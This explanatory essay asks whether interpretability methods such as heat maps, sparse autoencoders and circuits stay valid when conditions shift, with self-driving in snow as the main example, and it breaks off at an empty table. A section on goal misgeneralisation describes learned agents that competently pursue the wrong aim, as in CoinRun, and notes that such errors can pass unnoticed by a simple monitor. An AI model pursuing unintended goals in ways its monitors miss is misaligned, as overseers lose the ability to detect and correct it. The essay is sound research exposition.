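# Do explanations of AI models hold when deployment conditions change?

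## Explanations, training conditions and deployment conditions

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how the model gets from its input to its output. Most current models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that a network ends up following, so researchers have built tools that try to recover them, for instance by colouring the parts of an image that influenced a decision, or by finding the internal components that carry out some task. Researchers apply these tools to the inputs they have. The model is then used elsewhere, possibly in conditions for which nobody had any data, where the explanation may not hold.

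In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to predict the steering angle from an image of the road ahead. The training data was about 460 km of human driving on Estonian rally roads, mostly gravel, recorded in daylight between May and October. Some networks used camera images and others used images from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. On an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, the camera networks drove between 1.2 and 4.2 km per takeover by the safety driver. On snow in February, they immediately steered the car off the road. The LiDAR networks could still drive on snow, but their distance per takeover fell from roughly 4 km to between 226 and 425 metres.

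The camera result is harder to interpret because a software error swapped the red and blue channels in the winter runs. The same error affected snow-free runs in November, but the networks still drove around 700 metres between takeovers. So the swap probably does not explain the whole winter failure, although it made driving worse. Tampuu and colleagues did not expect correct colours to have helped much.

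Suppose somebody had studied one of the camera networks in August and found that it steered by the line where grey gravel meets green grass. That explanation could have been entirely correct, but it would not account for how the network steers in February, when the gravel and grass are both white.

### Training data and distributions

Training data are the examples that a model learns from, in this case pairs of an image and a steering angle. Their distribution is how often each kind of example occurs. Here, green verges appear all the time, heavy rain appears occasionally and snow never appears. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same conditions as the training data, but they can be new to the model, such as images of a new bend on a similar road in September. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from conditions that are absent from the training data or rare in them. A distribution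 shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions.

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) define "conditions" more precisely for driving. They describe an environment by five factors (rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals) and measure a shift by how many factors differ from the training set. In their simulator, moving from rural to urban scenes reduced the driving networks' performance by about 31% on average. Going from day to night reduced it by about the same amount, and going from dry weather to rain reduced it by about 7%.

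Snow did not always hurt performance. One network, trained only on dry summer days in the countryside, succeeded in 99.1% of its runs in winter snow but only 60.6% of its runs in a summer town. Its runs lasted under seven seconds each, and it received its images through BLIP-2, a large vision model pretrained on internet data that presumably contained plenty of snow. These details may explain the apparent contradiction with the Estonian result. OOD describes where an input comes from, not how well the model will handle it. An input is also OOD only relative to a particular body of training data, and a system assembled from several trained parts has more than one.

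The same terms apply to text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on web pages written after the models' training had ended, on financial filings with specialised vocabulary, and on prompts designed to provoke false statements. An OOD sentence is harder to recognise by eye than a snow-covered road. Even for images, engineers build detectors. The University of York's *automotive sax project* trained a network to mark the regions of a live picture that its training images did not sufficiently cover, and treats these marks as a sign that operating conditions have changed.

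Carmakers have a related term, the operational design domain, for the roads, weather and other conditions in which they design an automated vehicle to operate. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) describes the engineer's task as checking that the situations in which a model fails do not overlap with this domain. The manufacturer chooses the domain, which may not match the distribution of the training data. For example, a manufacturer could include light snow in the domain after training the model on very few snowy images.

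### What snow changes

Snow changes the input a car's sensors provide. A news report in the AI Incident Database on Volvo's self-driving project in Gothenburg mentions road markings buried in snow, dirt on a sensor lens, and snowflakes that a system might mistake for objects. In all of these cases, the correct action is the same as on a clear day because the road hasn't changed, but the model receives worse or less familiar input.

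Ice can also change the correct action while the image stays the same. A car has to brake earlier on ice, which may look just like wet asphalt. Slippery roads leave less time to correct a mistake and require a response calibrated to the road, according to the introduction to *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, a Changing Lanes newsletter interview with the winter-driving researcher Steven Waslander.

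Let x be the input and y the right output. Training examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Snow on the lens changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, while ice changes p(y | x), the distribution of right outputs for a given input.

When the inputs change, the model may start to compute something else, and the old explanation may become false. If only the right action changes, the explanation can stay true and the car can still crash. For example, "It brakes when the car in front is 30 metres away" is as accurate on ice as on dry asphalt, but 30 metres may be too short a distance to stop on ice. Someone who doesn't know that the road is icy can't discover this problem by looking inside the network. The Estonian winter test mostly tested changed inputs, because the networks never controlled the speed, which the team set at 80% of what a human had driven at the same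 spot.

### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of one input by how much it influenced the model's output. For an image, the scores can be drawn over the pixels as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Some methods compute the scores by tracing the output back through the network, while others blur or cover a patch of the image and observe how the output changes. Zablocki and colleagues report that heat maps for PilotNet, the steering network whose design the Estonian team adapted, highlighted lane markings, road edges and nearby cars.

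Stated reasons are explanations that the model produces in words. *RAG-Driver* (2024) describes a driving system built on a language model that accepts images. The system outputs a control signal, a sentence on what the car is doing, and a justification for that action. Treating the justification as an explanation assumes that the stated reason led to the control signal, but producing the two together does not guarantee this.

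The remaining kinds of explanation use activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the road is wet. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this does not show that the model uses it.

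A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from h. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which keeps x̂ close to x and most feature strengths at or near zero. People then name each feature after the inputs that activate it, such as "Arabic text" or "pedestrian", and claim that it stands for that concept inside the model. According to Joshi and colleagues, training establishes only that these features can rebuild the training activations using a few at a time, and another set might do so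 equally well.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. One common way to find a circuit is to run the model on example inputs, switch off its connections one at a time, and discard each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. Cirillo and colleagues point out that other inputs or a slightly different threshold can produce a different circuit.

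Claims in this research often go further than the evidence. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the experiments supported. That figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

### Ablation, faithfulness and AUC-ROC

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. The experimenter can set the component's activation to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or swap in the activation from another input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the swap on a network that classifies sounds. They gave it a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed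 from rain to vacuum cleaner. This is good evidence that the module influences the answer, at least for that pair of recordings. Ablation also depends on conditions, since an average taken over summer images may not be a neutral replacement in winter.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. For example, a heat map might highlight the lane markings in a camera image. If painting the markings out of the image barely changes the model's steering angle, the heat map is not faithful, even if it looks sensible. Unfaithful explanations that look sensible are a hazard because, as Zablocki and colleagues warn, developers may select explanations for how persuasive they are. Faithfulness is also always measured on some set of inputs, so a high score on images taken in sunshine guarantees little about images taken in snow.

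AUC-ROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a warning system might give scores of 9 and 4 to two moments just before a safety driver took over, and 7, 3 and 1 to three uneventful moments. The score before a takeover is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUC-ROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay the same when a system fails under distribution shift. If every score rises by 5 in snow, the AUC-ROC is still 0.83, but an alarm set to sound above 5 now sounds at all five moments.

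### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people ask whether an explanation "generalises", they may have any of these in mind:

1. Does the model still compute the same thing on the new inputs?
2. Does the explanation tool still work on them?
3. Does the explanation let someone predict what the model will do there?

An explanation of a model can fail under new conditions even if the model's weights stay the same, because which parts of a network produce a behaviour depends on the input. Cirillo and colleagues note that a component responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another set. For example, a steering network that follows the verge in summer might follow tyre tracks in the snow in winter.

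An explanation can fail because of limitations in the tool that produced it. Lim and colleagues studied SAEs and transcoders, which rebuild a component's output from its input. Under a shift, a model's activations lie along directions that the explainer did not learn from ID data. They split the resulting error into the part that would remain even with the best possible set of directions of the same size and the excess, which is due to the explainer. When they gradually shifted the inputs to a small test network, the original explainer's error rose, while the error of an explainer refitted to the new activations stayed nearly flat. The network was the same in both cases, so a poor reconstruction on snowy images is weak evidence that the model has switched to another method. Conversely, the model's method may change while the tool keeps working, as when a heat map correctly shows that the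 network has stopped using the road's edge in snow.

A heat map of a snowy road can't be made until there is a snowy picture, so by itself it describes what the network did but doesn't predict what it will do. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which involves choosing a shift that leaves the supposed mechanism intact but breaks the shortcuts that compete with it, then checking whether the explanation predicts the behaviour. For example, if a network steers by the road's edge and not by the greenness of the verge, recolouring the verge while leaving the edge alone should not change the steering.

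A model's driving can also be predicted without explaining the model. Tampuu and colleagues compared the networks' steering with a human's on recorded drives, and the average error correlated at −0.76 with the distance the networks later drove between takeovers. The correlation is based on 17 test drives, none on snow, and the recordings had to come from the same track in a similar season. A team that wants to know in August how its car will steer in February does not have such recordings yet, so an explanation would be useful in that case.

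## Why an explanation that fits sunny driving can fail in snow

Some explanations are precise enough to run as a program. "The network keeps the white line at the road's edge 1.5 metres to the right of the car" gives a steering angle for any picture that shows such a line. A team can therefore count the camera frames on which the explanation and the network give similar steering angles, for example within one degree of each other. Even 99% agreement is an average over the recorded frames, which may include hardly any snow. In February 2025 robotaxis served San Francisco and Las Vegas but not New York or Toronto, mainly because of weather, according to Changing Lanes.

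### What 99% agreement guarantees in snow

Let e be the share of all frames on which the explanation disagrees with the network, and let s be the share of frames that show snow. Let d₁ be the rate of disagreement within the snowy frames and d₂ the rate within the rest. Then

e = s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₂.

The second term can't be negative, so s·d₁ is at most e, and d₁ is at most e/s. A rate also can't exceed 1, so disagreement in snow can be as high as min(1, e/s). It reaches that maximum when as many of the disagreements as possible occur in snowy frames.

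Suppose a dataset has 100,000 frames, of which 100 are snowy, so s = 0.001. With 99% agreement, there are 1,000 disagreements, so the explanation may be wrong on every snowy frame. The same is true at 99.9% agreement, which leaves 100 disagreements. To guarantee at most 5% disagreement in snow, the team could allow only five disagreements in the whole dataset, or 99.995% agreement. If the dataset has no snowy frames, even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds in snow.

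The same expression applies to a model's ordinary mistakes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that a classifier with average error e has an error of exactly min(1, e/α) on the worst-off share α of its examples. A classifier that is right 90% of the time is therefore wrong on all of its worst tenth. The result is exact because the worst tenth consists, by definition, of the examples that went wrong. Snowy frames are a group picked in advance, so their rate of disagreement may be far below the bound. If disagreements were unrelated to the weather, about one of the 100 snowy frames would have a disagreement.

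There is some evidence that disagreements do cluster. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted simple, readable models to imitate complex ones that predicted income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then compared how well the simple models matched the complex ones for people of different sex or race. For disadvantaged groups, agreement was up to 21% below the average. This gap is far from the worst case, but all the groups were present in the data. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the explanation narrowed some gaps without closing them. A team could try this for snow only if it had snowy frames to reweight.

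Gaps can be larger on kinds of input that the data lacked. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified copy of a small language model matched the original's predictions almost perfectly on familiar patterns of brackets, but deviated considerably on new patterns that the original still handled well.

The bound is weaker if the team averages the size of the disagreement instead of counting frames, because a difference in degrees isn't capped at 1 as a fraction of frames is. In the dataset above, the mean difference could be 0.02 degrees over all frames and still be 20 degrees in snow.

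Scoring the snowy frames separately helps, but a hundred frames is a small sample. Even if the frames were independent and showed no disagreement, a true disagreement rate of 3% would still be plausible, since it would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). The frames are also unlikely to be independent, because at 30 frames per second a hundred frames cover only a little over three seconds of driving, perhaps on one street behind one lorry.

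### Two steering rules that coincide in sunshine

An explanation can agree with the network on every sunny frame that could ever be recorded and still fail in snow, because two rules can produce the same steering on all of those frames but differ in snow. This problem is separate from the shortage of snowy frames discussed above.

Here is a hypothetical case. A country road has dark asphalt, pale gravel verges, and a white line along the very edge of the asphalt. One network follows the painted line, keeping it 1.5 metres to the right of the car's centre. Another network follows the edge of the dark surface and keeps that edge 1.5 metres to the right. Let p be the distance to the paint and d the distance to the edge of the dark surface. With positive angles meaning "steer right" and k setting how sharply the car corrects, the two rules are

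θ = k(p − 1.5) and θ = k(d − 1.5).

In sunshine the dark surface ends where the paint begins, so p = d on every frame, and the rules give the same angle as each other and as any blend of them, θ = k(wp + (1 − w)d − 1.5). All of these rules therefore have the same error on the training examples. More sunny driving doesn't help distinguish them, because it only adds frames with p = d. Which rule the network learns depends on something other than the data, such as which is easier for that kind of network to learn.

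A heat map doesn't distinguish between the rules either. Both networks respond to the position of the same boundary in the image, where asphalt meets paint. Shifting those pixels changes how both networks steer, and a method that covers patches of the image covers the paint and the edge of the asphalt together. Even a completely faithful heat map would therefore show a bright strip along the road's edge for either network. The strip shows which part of the image matters, but not which property of that part the network uses. An engineer who saw it would probably write down "follows the lane marking", because that is how people describe their own driving.

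An edited picture could distinguish the two rules. Recolouring the white line to match the asphalt would remove the paint but make the dark surface only a little wider. However, someone would have to suspect the second rule already to think of that edit.

When it snows, the paint disappears and earlier traffic leaves two dark tyre tracks. The first network then has no line to follow. It still outputs a steering angle for every frame, but its rule no longer determines that angle. It might treat the white ridge between the tracks as a painted line. If the car were centred on the tracks, p would then be about 0, and the network would steer left until the ridge was 1.5 metres to the car's right.

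The second network can still detect a dark surface with a right-hand edge. Suppose each band is 30 cm wide and their centres are 1.5 metres apart. The outer edge of the right-hand band is then 0.9 metres from the middle of the tracks. To stay 1.5 metres from that edge, the car has to drive 60 cm to the left of the path other cars took, towards oncoming traffic. The network may also follow the tracks off the road if the last driver turned into a farmyard.

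The explanation "it follows the painted line" would have passed every sunny test on both networks, but it is true only of the first. The team could at least have used it to predict that the first network would lose its cue in snow. Snow did not change the second network, and the explanation was already false for it in sunny weather.

A network can also learn to use different inputs in different conditions. In the Changing Lanes interview, Steven Waslander describes training networks on camera and LiDAR data recorded at night. Performance improved when his group replaced the night-time camera images with plain black ones, because the network learned to ignore the camera and rely on the LiDAR. An explanation that correctly describes how such a network uses its camera during the day would therefore be wrong at night.

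### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Paint and asphalt are both sensible things to steer by, but training data also contain cues that no driver would use. In imitation learning, which trains a model to copy what an expert did in recorded situations, the model can learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this well-known problem causal confusion.

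The standard illustration is a thought experiment that introduces the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car has a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard, while another learns from the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard masked drives properly, but the other brakes only when the light is already on, because it treats the light as a cause of braking rather than an effect.

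The brake indicator light predicts braking in the recordings because braking lasts longer than one frame. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is on now and the driver is probably still braking. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light. When the light is off, the network doesn't brake, so the light stays off. This failure can happen in the same weather and on the same road, because switching from the human driver to the network is already a distribution shift.

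A heat map might well expose the brake-light network, because the light and the pedestrian are in different parts of the picture. It is harder to tell from a heat map whether a network relies on the paint or the edge of the asphalt, because they are in the same part of the picture.

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on simpler tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. They added the previous action to the network's input, which in Pong meant drawing it as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse.

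For driving, they point to results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's recent path as an input:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

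The network that was given its recent path imitated the recordings better but drove about half as far as the one that wasn't. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. That seems a bit too strong, because the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap and nobody looked inside the networks to see what they relied on. Still, checking an explanation only against the recordings could not have revealed the difference in driving.

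De Haan and colleagues use experiments to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. They train a single network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then let different versions act and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On the hopping robot, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. The method assumes that the inputs come as separate factors, such as "brake light on". Images don't, so for the video games another network first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. The method was not tested on realistic driving, where trying out each version would risk crashes.

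*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as still an open challenge for driving models, and notes that a model can score competitively using only its route and its ego status, meaning data on the car's own motion. A heat map over the camera image would miss the main influence on such a model, because the route and motion data aren't in the image. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to an architecture that mixes the car's motion with the scene before planning, and proposes one that keeps them separate. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a training module that uses a learned dictionary of driving contexts to weaken misleading correlations. Both papers report less dependence on shortcuts, but the 2025 paper's main planning result is open-loop, meaning that the planner's output was compared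 with recorded driving and the planner never drove. In Grand Theft Auto, the network given its recent path looked better on this kind of score.

### Lost skill and the wrong aim

When snow covers the line, the paint-following network can no longer steer, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls capability misgeneralisation. The network that follows tyre tracks into a farmyard steers smoothly the whole way, and the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation.

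*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second failure. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the trained player still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had required the same behavior throughout training, just as following the paint and following the edge of the asphalt did in the driving example.

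In another experiment, the player was trained in a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. In a test maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Their formal definition compares two accounts of the player's behaviour, one treating it as an agent pursuing some reward and the other as a device that carries out a fixed policy without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the player earns little of the intended reward under the new conditions and its behaviour is more probable under the agent account than under the device account. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. By that standard, the farmyard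 case counts only if the network could have stayed on the snowy road.

The two failures are not always easy to tell apart. The Estonian camera networks that immediately left the snowy road appear to have lost their skill, but a network that competently followed the darkest surface in view might also have left the road if that surface was a row of trees. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as most steering networks do.

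Better skills help a model that can't cope with new conditions, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that they can make a model with the wrong aim worse, because it then pursues that aim more competently. A car that handles ice better will also follow the wrong tracks more reliably, and a monitor that looks for jerky steering would miss the error because the car would steer smoothly.

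A few training examples in which two cues no longer coincide can change what a model learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the player kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. So a small share of snowy frames may or may not teach a network to steer by the right thing, and the number of frames alone doesn't determine which.

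### Which changes hurt driving most

Snow is only one of the changes a driving network meets. The study by Mallak and Maalouf, published in February 2026, varies five factors separately and together: scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Their simulator, VISTA, turns recordings of real drives into scenes that a network can steer through. Each network drove 100 runs per environment, and a run counted as a success if it lasted the full 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds.

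Three of the designs learned to steer directly from pixels: a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Three others put a small transformer on top of DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large pretrained vision models whose weights stayed fixed. Two more received 16 successive frames instead of one. The main training set consisted of 14 drives in the countryside on dry summer days, and the other road users were cars.

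The average drops in success, relative to each network's result in its own training conditions, were as follows:

| What changed | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Countryside to town | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |
| Countryside to town, day to night | 28.6% |
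| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Countryside to town, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Summer to winter, dry to snow, cars to animals | about 24.5% |
| Countryside to town, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6% |

The very large drops call for some caution. Rows that start in spring or autumn presumably come from networks trained in those seasons, and Mallak and Maalouf describe a spring network trained on five drives and an autumn network trained on one. Part of the 84.6% drop may therefore reflect thin training data rather than anything about spring.

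The design of the network mattered at least as much as the conditions. This table gives the success rate by the number of factors that changed:

| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer on DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer on CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
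| Transformer on BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Most of the drop in success rate for the single-frame networks without a pretrained model came with the first change. The vision transformer that received 16 frames succeeded in only 61.0% of runs in its training conditions. Its success rate was almost the same after one change (60.5%) but fell to 36.9% after three. Across all the new environments it averaged 49.2%, compared with 57.2% for the single-frame version. The BLIP-2 version was the most robust, but it took more than two seconds to process an image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres.

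The study can't isolate the effect of snow, because snow always came with winter. A vision transformer trained on winter snow succeeded in 98% of runs after one change, against 65% for a comparable network trained in summer. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that snowy training data gives the best protection against single changes. But their published results table includes only two winter environments, a snowy country road by day with cars and the same road with animals. If the comparison used the same list, the 98% measures little more than the effect of replacing cars with animals. Averaged over all the new environments, the summer network did slightly better, at 52.4% against 50.9%.

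Mallak and Maalouf tested how the networks drive, not what they compute, so these figures don't measure explanations. They are still relevant to checking an explanation, because the effects of the factors don't add up. Going from country to town and from day to night together reduced driving performance slightly less than either change alone, while some combinations of season and darkness reduced it far more than the changes in the top rows of the table. If explanations behave similarly, a team can't check one at night, check it again in town, and infer that it holds in town at night.

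Checking every combination takes a lot of data. Two scenes, four seasons, three kinds of weather, two times of day and two kinds of road user make 96 combinations, though a few are unrealistic, such as snow in summer. Real recordings are spread very unevenly, but even if 100,000 frames were divided equally among all 96, each would have about 1,040. By the e/s bound, overall agreement would then have to reach about 99.95% to guarantee at most 5% disagreement in each combination.

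## Heat maps and feature attributions when conditions change

Checking an explanation in 96 combinations of conditions requires recordings from all of them. Heat maps seem to avoid this problem because the tool computes a new one for each frame, even when a car drives on a snowy road for the first time. How useful that map is depends on how the tool computes it.

### From gradients to a heat map

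Let x be a camera image and f(x) the steering angle that a network outputs for it. The simplest heat map is the gradient

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x,

which has one number for each pixel in each colour channel. The number is the rate at which the angle changes as that pixel gets brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 turns the wheel by another 0.002 degrees, the pixel's score is 0.2. The tool draws large scores in warm colours and small ones in cold colours.

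Gradients can differ sharply between almost identical images. A method called SmoothGrad reduces this by making n copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging the gradients:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²).

A gradient also misses anything that has already had its full effect. Suppose the steering angle rises by 10 degrees per unit of brightness of the white line until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays at 5 degrees. If the line's brightness is 0.9, making it slightly brighter or darker changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the line doesn't appear on the heat map. Removing the line altogether would still change the angle by 5 degrees. Integrated gradients, another common method, fades the image in from a blank baseline x₀ and adds up the gradients along the way:

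(x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα.

With a black baseline, the gradient is 10 for the first five-ninths of the fade and 0 afterwards. The line's score is 0.9 × 10 × 5/9 = 5 degrees, which is the right total.

Several of the studies below use Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the gradient of the output with respect to it, then adds the grids together. The result is a blurry map of large regions.

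### Covering parts of the image

Masking methods score patch i by how much the output changes when a baseline colour covers it:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered).

Covering one patch at a time works badly when two patches carry the same information. Suppose a network steers 6 degrees when both the painted line and the verge are visible, 5 degrees with only the line, 3 degrees with only the verge, and 0 with neither. Covering the line reduces the steering by 3 degrees and covering the verge reduces it by 1, which leaves 2 of the 6 degrees unexplained.

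Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be revealed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, give the formula for part j out of p parts:

Sⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · ( val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ).

The sum runs over all sets T of other parts, and val(T) is the output when the model is given only the parts in T, minus the average output. The line adds 5 degrees if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. The verge adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The two values now sum to 6.

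### A covered image is also out-of-distribution

No camera ever recorded a road with a black square floating over the verge. When the network's output changes, part of the change may be a reaction to the square. Let x be the original image, x_b the image with the line covered, and x′ a realistic photograph of the same road without a line. Then

f(x) − f(x_b) = [f(x) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x_b)].

Masking measures only the sum of the two brackets. The first is the effect of the line, which the engineer wants to know. The second is the effect of having a square there instead of a normal road without a line.

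The second bracket can account for the whole result. The network from the previous section steers by the edge of the dark surface, θ = k(d − 1.5). If we cover the half metre just beyond the asphalt in black, the cover looks like more asphalt, d goes from 1.5 to 2 metres, and the angle changes by 0.5k. If the cover is the colour of pale gravel, d and the angle stay the same. The patch is therefore either important or irrelevant to the network, depending only on the colour of the cover.

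This also makes it hard to compare heat maps across seasons. On a snowy road, a black square covering part of the image looks like bare asphalt, while a white square almost disappears. If the August and February maps differ, the network may be processing the scene differently, or the square may simply resemble something else against the snow.

Some gradient methods also rely on altered images. Integrated gradients uses a series of dimmed copies of the image, starting from a baseline, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies with added noise. The plain gradient uses only the real image, but it shows only how the model's output responds to tiny changes in that image.

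One remedy is to fill the hidden parts with realistic content. The value function that Mougan and colleagues use does this in principle, because it averages the output over inputs that agree with the visible parts:

val(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] − E[f(X)].

The tool then needs a model of realistic content, which it learns from familiar data. A tool trained only on summer images will fill the gaps in a snowy road with summer scenery. The averaging also assigns scores to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose f(x) = b·x₂, so the model doesn't use x₁, and both inputs have mean 0, equal variance and correlation ρ. The formula then gives x₁ a score of ½ρb·x₁. Similarly, if a braking network didn't use the dashboard light, its heat map would still highlight the dashboard, because the light and the pedestrian tend to occur together. If that correlation weakened in winter, the dashboard's score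 would shrink although the network hadn't changed.

Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to a model often use images unlike those the model was trained on. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a popular test called fidelity, which replaces random sets of pixels with baseline values and measures the correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting change in output. For handwritten digits, they blacken half of the pixels, and for chest X-rays, they replace 1,500 values with those of an average test image. Because the network was trained on real digits and X-rays, a high fidelity score partly reflects how well the attribution predicts the network's response to damaged images.

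### Measuring stability under distribution shift

Li, Qiao and colleagues nevertheless used such scores in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (CVPR 2023), and reported that heat maps get worse on new kinds of input. They tested networks on camera locations absent from the training data, using Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The fidelity of the Grad-CAM maps dropped sharply at the new locations. Even when the network named the animal correctly, the map often highlighted background such as tree branches. In tabular data on urban land use, attributions also agreed less with established scientific knowledge on continents held out from training.

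To remedy this, they blended inputs from different conditions and trained the network so that the explanation of a blend matched the blend of the original inputs' explanations. Compared with ordinary training, this raised fidelity at unseen camera locations by 6.0% and accuracy by 6.9%. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four different collections, the gains were 2.1% and 2.0%.

The improvement in accuracy suggests that the original maps were at least partly right. If the network used branches to recognise animals, a map that highlighted branches was faithful, and the defect was in the network. Fidelity is supposed to distinguish a faulty map from a faulty network, but the training method changes the network and its maps together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop came from Grad-CAM.

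Similar maps aren't necessarily good maps. In a variant in the same study, Li and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that enforces consistency but kept the other constraint. The maps became 63.6% more alike across the VLCS collections than under ordinary training, but fidelity fell by 6.8% and accuracy by 3.4%. A tool that highlighted the centre of every picture would produce even more stable maps, regardless of how the model made its predictions.

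In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (December 2025), Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan tested masking-based explanations, which divide a picture into regions and greedily pick the ones that best support the network's answer. They added a confidence term to the search. To compute it, they perturbed the network's weights with random noise, using more noise for inputs far from the training data, and measured how unusual the resulting gradients were compared with those on training images. The search then prefers regions on which the network behaves normally.

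They scored explanations in two ways. Insertion starts from a blank picture, reveals the regions from most to least important, and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way, so higher is better. Deletion removes the regions in the same order, so lower is better. The familiar pictures were CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The results with one way of dividing up the pictures were as follows:

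| Test pictures | Insertion, earlier method | Insertion, new method | Deletion, earlier method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
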